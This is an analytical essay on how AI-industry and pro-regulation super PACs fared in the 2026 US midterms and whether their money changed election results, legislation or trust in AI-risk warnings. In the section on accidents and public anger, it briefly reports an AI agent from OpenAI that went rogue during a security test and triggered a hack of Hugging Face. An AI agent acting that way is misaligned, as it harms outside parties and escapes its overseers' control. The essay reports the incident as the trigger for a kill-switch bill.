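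The same distinction probably explains Bloomberg's total. Leading the Future's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed, and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. So about $55 million had left its accounts, twice what the industry's side reported as independent expenditures. Adding Public First's $63 million gives $118 million, close to Bloomberg's figure. The two lower totals are more useful for studying results because each dollar in them is tied to a particular race.

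### Leading the Future's losses

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered, and lists three: Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, Aaron Flint's House race in Montana's 1st District and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina's 1st. All three candidates were Republicans.

The two House races are weak evidence about the effect of the network's money, because the network backed both candidates in their primaries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, records $509,000 from Leading the Future for Buckhout in her primary, which she won. The only AI money White lists in Buckhout's general election is the $612,000 that Guardrails Alliance spent against her.

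In Montana, the network's Republican arm spent $590,428 on Flint. When Leading the Future announced its support in the spring, he was facing a primary, and Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. The network was probably trying to choose the nominee for a safe seat, and the national swing to the Democrats then made the seat competitive.

In South Carolina, by contrast, the network spent heavily in the general election. Graham's brother Lindsey died after winning the Republican nomination, so she had to win a new primary, which went to a runoff. Estimates of the AI money that supported her range from $3.2 million in FEC records, according to Gage, to the $4.8 million that Stan reports. White's figure of almost $4.1 million covers both the runoff and the general election.

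Graham's Democratic opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, ran "Data Center Darline" advertisements that presented her as a puppet of the president, more concerned with promoting his data centre than with the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews won by 91,810 votes.

A bad year for Republicans can't fully explain this, because South Carolina's other Republicans mostly did well on the same day.

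| South Carolina, 3 November 2026 | Republican | Democrat | Republican margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 46.6% | 51.1% | −4.5 points |
| Governor | 51.6% | 47.1% | +4.5 points |
| Attorney general | 52.3% | 47.6% | +4.7 points |
| All seven House seats combined | 50.7% | 48.1% | +2.6 points |

Graham received about 99,000 fewer votes than the Republican candidate for governor, and Andrews received about 83,000 more than the Democratic candidate. Roughly 9 points of the Senate margin therefore came from something specific to that race.

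The AI money is a plausible cause of Graham's loss. It gave Andrews a true and memorable criticism of her opponent at a time when many voters blamed data centres for their electricity bills. But Graham had been a senator for less than four months and lacked her brother's long record in the state, and Andrews may have been a good candidate. The election returns don't show how much each factor mattered, but they make it hard to argue that the network's millions helped Graham much, unless she would otherwise have lost by even more.

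### Public First's results

Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. Brad Carson, the network's co-founder, said afterwards, "We showed our might." Most of the Democrats the network backed won and most of the Republicans lost, as the best-known races show. The table leaves out Wiener, whose opponent was also a Democrat.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
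| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would give the right result for 11 of these 12 candidates, and knowing which network had backed each one would not improve the guess.

The exception, Ricketts, shows that a win can be weak evidence of a group's influence. Public First spent $263,000 to support him in his primary. In the general election, where an independent came unexpectedly close to beating him, the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million on his side.

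Public First's $960,000 for Marques in Alabama also went to his primary. He won the nomination in a district whose new boundaries favoured Republicans, then lost to the sitting Democrat, Shomari Figures. The money may have decided the nomination without gaining the network an ally in Congress.

The two networks supported opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District, where Moskowitz beat Singer. Gage lists this as a win for Leading the Future outside its safe seats but doesn't count it among the network's competitive races. The race probably belongs among them, because the district leans Republican by 3 points on the Cook Political Report's index, which compares a district's presidential vote with the nation's. Republicans had redrawn Florida's map in the spring and expected to win 24 of the state's 28 House seats, but won 20.

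If the Florida race was competitive, Leading the Future won at least one competitive race, and it did so against Public First. But the Democratic share of Florida's House vote rose by more than 6 points from 2024, which would normally be enough to win a district like this one. Moskowitz was also a sitting member of Congress. He could well have won if neither network had spent anything.

### Why win rates mislead

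Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite from competitive ones. In *Election results*, White defines a competitive general election as one that independent raters call a toss-up or say only leans towards one party.

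| Fairshake's candidates in 2026 | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites | 74 | 0 | 100% |
| Competitive races | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| **Total** | **84** | **8** | **91%** |

If Fairshake's money had no effect and each competitive race was a coin toss, the network would still expect to win all 74 races where it backed the favourite and 9 of the 18 competitive ones. That is 83 of 92, or 90%, and it actually won 84. A group can push its win rate as high as it likes by giving small sums to more candidates who can't lose.

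Counting dollars instead of races has a different weakness, because one expensive race can dominate the total. White found that in the 12 competitive races with crypto or AI money that had a result by the morning after the election, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money went to the Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, the groups had spent more on the winning side, although they had still backed the loser in most of the races.

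Crypto groups tried to beat the same Democrat, Sherrod Brown, twice in Ohio. He lost in 2024 after they spent $40 million, and Fairshake took the credit. Two years later they spent over 50 percent more to keep him from returning, and he won. Brown faced a different Republican, Jon Husted, the second time, so the comparison is less clean than Levitt's. But the national mood had changed far more than the spending had, and it seems the better explanation for both results.

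The AI networks' records before November had the same flaw as Fairshake's. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races, losing only Bores'. At the end of June, when both networks already had many winners, Fortune still judged that the AI companies were getting very little for their money.

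### Primaries where the money may have mattered

The research suggests that spending is more likely to affect primaries that are close or have no obvious favourite. Illinois held several of these in March. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the two industries mostly lost. Leading the Future backed Jackson and Melissa Bean, and only Bean won. Fairshake spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary, but she won it and then the seat.

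Fairshake did better in competitive primaries across the country than in competitive general elections, where it won one in four. White counts $48.5 million of crypto money in those primaries, of which $30.8 million, a little under two thirds, went to the winning side. Both results fit the research, but the crypto groups may also have picked stronger candidates in the primaries.

Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is the most likely case of money from donors worried about AI changing a result. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the $1.6 million from Public First had probably helped her. The day after the vote, she led by just over 1,000 votes and the race was heading for a recount.

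Even by Levitt's low estimate, the money could have decided this race. If every $250,000 added a third of a percentage point, Public First's $1.6 million would have added about 2 points to Foushee's share, and she needed only about half a point. The true effect was probably smaller, because later advertisements tend to add less than early ones. But Foushee needed only about 500 people to choose her instead of her opponent, Nida Allam, so Public First could have changed the result by persuading one person for every $3,200 it spent.

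Money may also have changed the result of Rutinel's primary in Colorado. You Can Push Back, Chris Larsen's super PAC, spent $977,000 supporting him before he won the nomination. Public First then spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in a general election where Democrats already had the advantage. Judging by the research, Larsen's money was more likely to affect the result.

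### The sweep by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

The groups that attacked candidates over AI money had the most impressive record. Gage writes that they were "11 for 11", because all six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election.

Both lists include Husted, so there were ten candidates in all. Tomorrow Together's other targets were Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas and four House Republicans: Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan. Guardrails Alliance's other targets were Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely of Arizona and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. The count also leaves out primaries, where Guardrails Alliance spent money to help Bores, who lost.

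Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage points out that this makes the effect of the money hard to separate from the national swing. If the groups' spending changed nothing and each candidate had an 80% chance of losing, the chance that all ten would lose is about 11% (0.8^10). The last column treats Gomez's race as 50-50 because both candidates were Democrats, so a swing between the parties couldn't help either one.

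| Chance that each target would lose anyway | All ten lose | Nine Republicans lose, and so does Gomez at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 2% |
| 80% | 11% | 7% |
| 90% | 35% | 19% |

The answer depends heavily on the loss rate, which White's list of 12 competitive races helps estimate. Republicans lost 11 of them, winning only in Nebraska. Three of the losers, Husted, Marshall and Buckhout, were among the groups' own targets; excluding their races, Republicans lost eight of nine, or 89%. That is a small sample of races chosen by crypto and AI groups, but it suggests that the bottom row of the table is the relevant one.

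The multiplication also wrongly treats the races as independent. Suppose each candidate's chance of losing was equally likely to be 95% or 65%, depending on the size of the national swing. The average is still 80%, but the chance that all ten lose rises from 11% to 31%, because in a very good year for Democrats nearly everyone on the list loses.

Tomorrow Together bought its advertisements against Husted and Marshall in October, when polls could already show which Republicans were in trouble. A group that chose vulnerable Republicans late in a Democratic year could expect a roughly clean record even if no voter remembered its advertisements. This doesn't prove that the attacks failed, because a loss rate of 90% left hardly any room for them to show an effect.

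Gomez's defeat is the most interesting of the ten because party can't explain it. But he was vulnerable before AI money entered the race. In 2022 he kept the seat by less than 3 points against another Democrat who ran to his left.

Rich donors with other aims also did badly that night. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost after spending heavily on their own campaigns.

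### How many votes AI decided

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the time they voted. A CNN poll in September found that over 75% had fears and concerns about its growth, Rouhandeh reported. In May, seven in ten told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their community.

The local ballot measures are the clearest sign that this unease affected how people voted. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures on data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures had no party labels and each covered a single subject, so they measure opinion more directly than any congressional race. But local measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have organised, and people can vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills without having any view on the safety of AI models.

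AI's effect on the races for Congress is harder to tell. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Newsweek had scored members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election, or 87%, were "boosters" of AI. The figure means little without the same percentage for Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress tend to be boosters of data centres, so many of those who lost would be boosters whatever voters had been thinking about.

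The strongest evidence that AI mattered is the NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. A few months earlier, Blue Rose Research had ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues. The two results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions, and a voter who called AI a major factor could say the same about prices, health care and Trump.

The opposing view is that AI changed few votes. In July, Axios reported that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek after the election that it had been "about costs and corruption". He saw data centres as an example of both, since their builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for power. On this view, many of the 56% were angry about their bills and would have been angry at Republicans even if nobody had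 mentioned AI.

Husted sponsored a bill to stop data centres from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households, but it didn't become law. Brown ran an advertisement accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and used a huge data centre in north-west Ohio as the example. Voters who responded to the advertisement may have cared about AI, subsidies or just the cost of living.

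An issue can matter to most voters, change very few votes and still decide seats. In an invented example, 56 out of 100 voters call AI a major factor, but 54 of them would have voted the same way without it. The other two switch from the Republican to the Democrat, which moves the margin by 4 points. In South Carolina, Andrews would have lost if about 46,000 of her voters, a little over 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen Graham instead. A shift of that size is believable given the exit poll, but pollsters didn't ask people how they would have voted if AI had not been an issue.

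If the issue of AI did decide some seats, spending by donors worried about catastrophic risk was at most part of the reason. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek, about twice what the AI super PACs on both sides had reported spending in the whole election.

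## How far the money changed what legislators do

Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, and the seat went to a man who had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores. Winning a race like that can gain a donor nothing, and even a losing campaign can help the donor if the spending changes how the winner or other legislators behave.

Money could change what legislators do in three ways. It might get donors meetings that other people can't get, which office diaries would show. It might frighten legislators into dropping a bill, and the sign would be sponsors weakening or abandoning bills after a group attacks somebody else. It might also push politicians to take up a subject they had ignored, in which case more candidates and more bills would deal with it.

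### Who gets a meeting

Donors mostly give to politicians who agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them. Donors would therefore get more meetings even if nobody in a politician's office cared about the money, which makes most of the research on this question hard to interpret.

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided the problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked the offices of 191 House members, all from the same party, for a half-hour meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district about a dozen CREDO supporters, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, had agreed to attend.

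The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one at random from each group to receive an email about "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with the phrase "local constituents" instead. The donor email did not name the politicians the donors had given to.

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
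|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including those two | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors didn't get more meetings, but they met with higher-ranking people. The top row is based on small numbers, eight offices against three, though a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for meetings with members was weaker.

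The experiment provides very little evidence about votes. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. There is also some evidence against a general advantage for donors. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no sign that officials favoured donors. But officials are legally required to answer records requests, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to see.

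Somebody who gives a super PAC $1 million can probably expect at least as good a reception from legislators as a dozen unnamed donors would get. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, acknowledged that his gifts had bought him meetings with congressional leaders. The campaign for pandemic funding shows that such meetings may achieve little.

### What the pandemic donors got

The Bankman-Fried brothers' lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, asked for $30 billion but didn't get it when the 2021 budget bill collapsed. In March 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, which Congress didn't provide.

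Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of the annual spending bill that Biden signed in December 2022. The act set up a White House office for pandemic preparedness and changed how health agencies plan for outbreaks, but it created nothing like the multi-year fund the donors wanted. Its main authors, Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr, led the Senate's health committee. They had just lived through COVID-19 and already knew that pandemics were a problem. The group's 26 lobbyists may have improved a few clauses, but there is no good evidence that the act depended on them.

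The 13 House members whom Protect Our Future had helped to elect took their seats a few days later. All were Democrats, and Republicans had just won the House, so none of them could have set a committee's agenda. By then FTX had collapsed. The lobbying group had lost its main donor, and the politicians he had supported were deciding what to do with his money. The California ballot initiative, on which the group and Dustin Moskovitz had spent more than $20 million, never went to a vote. In September 2023 Congress let parts of the main federal pandemic preparedness law expire.

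COVID-19 was also fading from politics in those months, so the loss of the money doesn't fully explain the effort's decline. But the effort had relied on one donor and had no organised voters, so little was left to sustain it once he was gone. His candidates won 13 seats, but the donors got almost none of the funding they had asked for.

### Fear of being the next target

Deterrent spending is hard to study because when a threat to spend works, no money is spent. Kalla and Broockman compare scholars who study only the money spent to police who judge how much guns help robbers by looking only at robberies in which somebody fires.

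The best evidence on whether election spending changes what legislators do comes from the states. About half of them banned companies from spending independently on elections until *Citizens United* ended the bans in 2010. In a 2021 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines compared those states with the others. The states that lost their bans went on to adopt policies friendlier to business, but only on subjects that matter to companies. Legislators may have feared that companies would spend against them, but the study can't separate this from other possible reasons, such as different people winning office.

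The cryptocurrency industry's experience also fits. After Fairshake's spending in 2024, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. But voters in the same election chose a president who had promised to help the industry, so the law might have passed anyway.

Bores made the clearest prediction about AI, warning before his primary that his defeat would scare politicians everywhere away from the subject. He also claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI. Gizmodo reported the claim on the day of the primary but included no reply from the leaders. Bores was campaigning on his willingness to talk about AI, so he had a reason to make his party sound timid. If the leaders gave that advice, it would also have been ordinary caution, since few voters then ranked AI among their main concerns.

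Bores lost on 23 June. On 23 July two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed one of the strictest AI bills of the year. By October hundreds of candidates were advertising about data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Hashim and Irwin. If party leaders did tell candidates to keep quiet, many candidates ignored them. Some legislators may still have been frightened out of introducing bills, and nobody can count those bills, but a general chill of the kind Bores predicted would have been visible.

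Leading the Future then weakened its own warning by spending $200,000 in the autumn to support Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The network may have seen no conflict, because it says it wants national rules and Moran's bill would set one. Or it may have wanted an ally in a safe Republican seat. Either way, a legislator who compared Moran with Bores could not have worked out which kind of AI bill the network punished. The support doesn't seem to have quietened Moran, who contributed an essay, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, to Transformer's series on the 2028 election.

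The pro-regulation side made its own threat on 7 October, when Guardrails Action promised in a letter, reported by Gold, to oppose politicians who would not commit to safety regulations. On the same day, Curi reported that the group's super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, planned to attack three candidates backed by Leading the Future, which gave candidates an example of the threatened opposition.

The letter probably changed few positions before the vote, which was less than four weeks away, but it may have an effect later. All the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance attacked in the general election lost. Most would probably have lost anyway, but nervous legislators may still attribute the defeats to the spending, and deterrence depends on what they believe the money did. Fairshake benefited from the same mistaken belief after Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024.

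### Preemption and the state laws

Leading the Future's donors wanted preemption most, so what happened to it is the fairest test of what their money achieved. Lori Trahan, a Democratic House member from Massachusetts who writes AI bills, gives the history from the opposing side in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

| When | What happened | What the networks were doing |
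|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, 99–1 | Neither network existed |
| September 2025 | California's governor signed SB 53 | Leading the Future had launched a month earlier and named California as a priority |
| Late 2025 | The White House failed to get the ban into a defence bill | Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, although its filings showed $50 million; Public First had just started |
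| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got legislators to weaken the RAISE Act | Leading the Future had begun its campaign against Bores a month earlier |
| By late 2026 | Illinois had the first US law requiring yearly independent audits of leading AI developers | Leading the Future had named Illinois as a priority and spent in its primaries |

The Senate's 99–1 vote came before any of the spending, so Public First can't take credit for it. The vote also shows how hard Leading the Future's task was. The network needed Congress to enact a proposal that only one senator had voted to keep, and after a year of spending Congress had not done so. When the attempt to pass it through the defence bill failed, the administration ordered the Justice Department to take legal action against states with their own AI laws. The order did not repeal those laws, and the network's donors still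 wanted Congress to act.

Three of the four states where Leading the Future had planned to start now have laws aimed at the most advanced AI models. That is a poor result for a group that set out to discourage such laws, although the New York case is less clear. Hochul softened the RAISE Act about five weeks after the attack on Bores began. She was about to run for re-election and might well have noticed a new super PAC that said it had more than $100 million.

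But there are good reasons to doubt that the super PAC caused Hochul to weaken the act. AI companies could lobby her directly, California already had a milder law she could copy, and the White House was threatening states that went further. We can't tell from the timing alone which of these mattered. By December 2026, according to Trahan, Hochul wanted to build on the act.

Congress could still preempt state laws in a different form. In September 2026, while senators were drafting a national framework, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter to the Senate's leaders from a coalition that ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The coalition asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum standard that states would be free to exceed. Its position on state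 laws is stricter than that of Public First, whose co-founder Brad Carson would accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal law.

### Money, accidents and public anger

It is hard to credit the AI bills of 2026 to spending by pro-regulation donors, because a series of alarming incidents that summer may also have prompted legislators to act. In July OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Lieu and Moran proposed a bill within days, according to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that was putting lives or the economy at risk. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them, according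 to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

Public First had raised $80 million by the end of June without producing a kill switch bill, but an accident led to one in less than two weeks. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September also pointed to the summer's incidents and to whistleblowers. Hashim and Irwin are sympathetic to regulation and had good reason to praise the pro-regulation groups, but they put most weight on the incidents and the backlash that followed.

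Public anger was another separate cause. It made voting for AI rules safer for legislators, but it didn't determine which rules they wrote. Much of it was about data centres and electricity bills, and anger over those issues was not a demand for independent inspectors inside AI laboratories.

This is where the donors' influence would be easiest to see, if it exists. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to set safety and transparency requirements for advanced AI. She is now strengthening it. Her new version would:

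- place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies;
- make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents;
- let the government order a company to fix a problem, or pause a model, when the company has failed to control a catastrophic risk.

In July Anthropic had asked for something similar, with government checks on companies' safety claims and the power to block a release. The overlap could equally mean that donors and their allies shaped the bill, that Anthropic and Trahan were reacting to the same events, or that Trahan had reached these views herself. She credits "months of feedback from a broad coalition of stakeholders", a description too broad to show who influenced the bill. Drafts from before and after the meetings would help to settle the question, but outsiders rarely see them.

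The claim that the money put AI on the agenda is stronger for the New York race than for the whole country. The two main networks spent $21.3 million on Bores alone, and he told The Intercept afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. Reporters covered that primary for months because of the money, and candidates elsewhere had to consider which network might spend against them. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* that by November candidates had to take a position on AI. But he also listed data centres and the power of large tech companies, which would have become issues even without a super PAC devoted to catastrophic risk.

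Most likely, the incidents prompted legislators to act when they did, and public anger made it safe for them to do so. The money probably mattered most by keeping experts, draft rules and friendly politicians ready for that moment. This would be a real contribution, but much of it came from ordinary advocacy rather than television advertisements about immigration and drug prices.

### The Congress of January 2027

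Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the midterms improved the prospects of AI regulation more than the networks' spending did, though AI probably decided few votes. Voters turned against Republicans over prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, which gave control of Congress to Democrats, who were more inclined to regulate AI.

Committee chairs matter most at the start, because they decide which bills get a hearing and can demand documents from companies. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects Democrats to use that power. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue.

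It is too early to know which committees most of the winners backed by pro-regulation groups will sit on, because party leaders usually assign seats around the start of a new Congress. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles much technology legislation, but new members seldom join it, so Scott Wiener, who has taken two AI bills through a legislature, may have to work through other members at first. Valerie Foushee is better placed for now because she already helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI.

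The updated FRONTIER Act is an obvious candidate for an early vote. Hashim predicted that a bill on the most advanced models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that President Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The technology writer Casey Newton was more cautious, recalling that Congress talked for years after 2016 about regulating social media but never did so seriously.

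On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Those totals are a reason for some caution about how far the money changed what legislators do.

| | Votes needed | Democrats, on that estimate | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass most bills in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
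| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 261 | 29 |

Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), so a bill he dislikes would need far more Republican votes than one he is willing to sign. Public First had spent money on Republicans for this reason, but most of those it backed lost. Its best hope may be Republicans like Moran, who took up the issue after the summer's accidents and accepted help from the other side.

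Both networks will probably return for the 2028 presidential election. Leading the Future ended the 2026 campaign with a little over $20 million and says its work will last several elections. Public First says it raised more than $100 million and spent more than $63 million, so it may have had up to about $40 million left. Some of that may be Anthropic's money, which can't go to elections.

They will also have more competition for politicians' attention. In November a Democratic group began working out what the party should offer voters who worry about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Current balances are a poor guide to 2028 because a few donors can change them quickly. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days in June, Axios reported, and Leading the Future went from its best fundraising quarter to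 no new donations within a year.

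## Whether campaign spending weakens warnings about AI

Most members of the new Congress and the voters who elected them can't check a warning about AI catastrophe for themselves. No such catastrophe has happened, AI companies hold much of the evidence, and experts disagree about what it means. Voters and legislators therefore have to decide whether to trust the people giving the warnings. If campaign spending makes those people look less trustworthy, the donors could help their candidates win but fail to convince Congress and the public of the risk.

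Campaign spending could reduce trust in the people who warn about AI. Audiences may suspect that the donors would profit from the rules they are paying for. Audiences may also associate the donors with Sam Bankman-Fried, or come to see AI safety as one party's cause. And the people giving the warnings may become less honest because they are trying to win an election.

### How much a warning should count

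Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how much suspected self-interest matters. It multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

In a hypothetical example, a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert with nothing to gain then gives a warning. The voter thinks such an expert would give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Because the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, the voter's odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

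Now suppose the speaker would gain from regulation and would give the same warning 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The ratio falls to 4/3, the odds become 4 to 27, and the voter's belief rises only from 10% to about 13%. The warning may still be true, but the voter learns little from it because they expected to hear it either way.

In the reverse case, regulation would hurt the speaker. This person is reluctant to speak up, and does so 40% of the time if the danger is real but only 5% of the time if it isn't.

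| The speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Ratio | Voter's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Would gain from regulation | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Would lose from regulation | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |
| Equally likely to gain or lose, as far as the voter knows | 60% | 32.5% | 1.8 | 17% |

The last row is much closer to the 13% than to the 47%, because people who would gain give far more of the warnings than people who wouldn't. So doubt about a speaker's motives is nearly as damaging as proof of self-interest. This is a problem for Public First, whose super PACs got most of their money from donors the public can't identify. Transformer criticised that secrecy on grounds of accountability to voters, but it also means that donors who have nothing to gain can't get credit for being disinterested.

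When donors pay to promote rules that would burden them, their warnings about AI ought to be more credible, because the spending shows they are sincere. But someone who has spent a career expecting AI to transform the world might sincerely hold a mistaken belief and pay a lot to act on it.

### What experiments have found

Real audiences seem to react in the direction that Bayes' rule implies, even though they don't calculate. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, gave students an argument about the powers of the courts and attributed it to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

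Knowing who paid for research also affects how experts judge it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government had. The doctors discounted company-funded trials even when they were well designed. If legislators treat AI companies' safety research the same way, they will distrust even careful work.

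In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) tested political advertising and found that people who had seen a group's attack advertisement thought better of the candidate it attacked if they also learned who had funded the group.

Taking a public position may hurt credibility less than having a financial stake. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. Urging action on climate change generally didn't hurt the scientist's credibility, but recommending more nuclear power stations did.

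None of these experiments was about AI, and there seems to be no published experiment that varies who pays for a warning about it. A researcher could show everyone the same warning, tell a random half that the speaker had given $1 million to a super PAC, and compare how many people in each group believed it. The experiment would cost far less than a House race. Until someone runs one, any estimate of how much the spending reduced trust is a guess based on research about other topics.

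### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, for instance to keep competitors out. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

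Public First did not exist until the following month, and Anthropic first gave to it in February 2026. The campaign money therefore can't have created the suspicion, which came from Anthropic's business and lobbying, but it may have helped the suspicion spread.

Sacks's economic argument is that safety rules impose fixed costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. Suppose that following a law costs any AI developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, while a startup with $100 million in annual revenue would pay 20%.

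Anthropic's main answer is that the laws it supports exempt small companies. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that California's SB 53 doesn't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups made no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. In August 2026 he said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

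The exemption is a good answer for SB 53, because the startup in the example would pay nothing. It is a weaker answer for a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn. That bill set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point, since computing gets cheaper every year and more companies will pass any fixed threshold.

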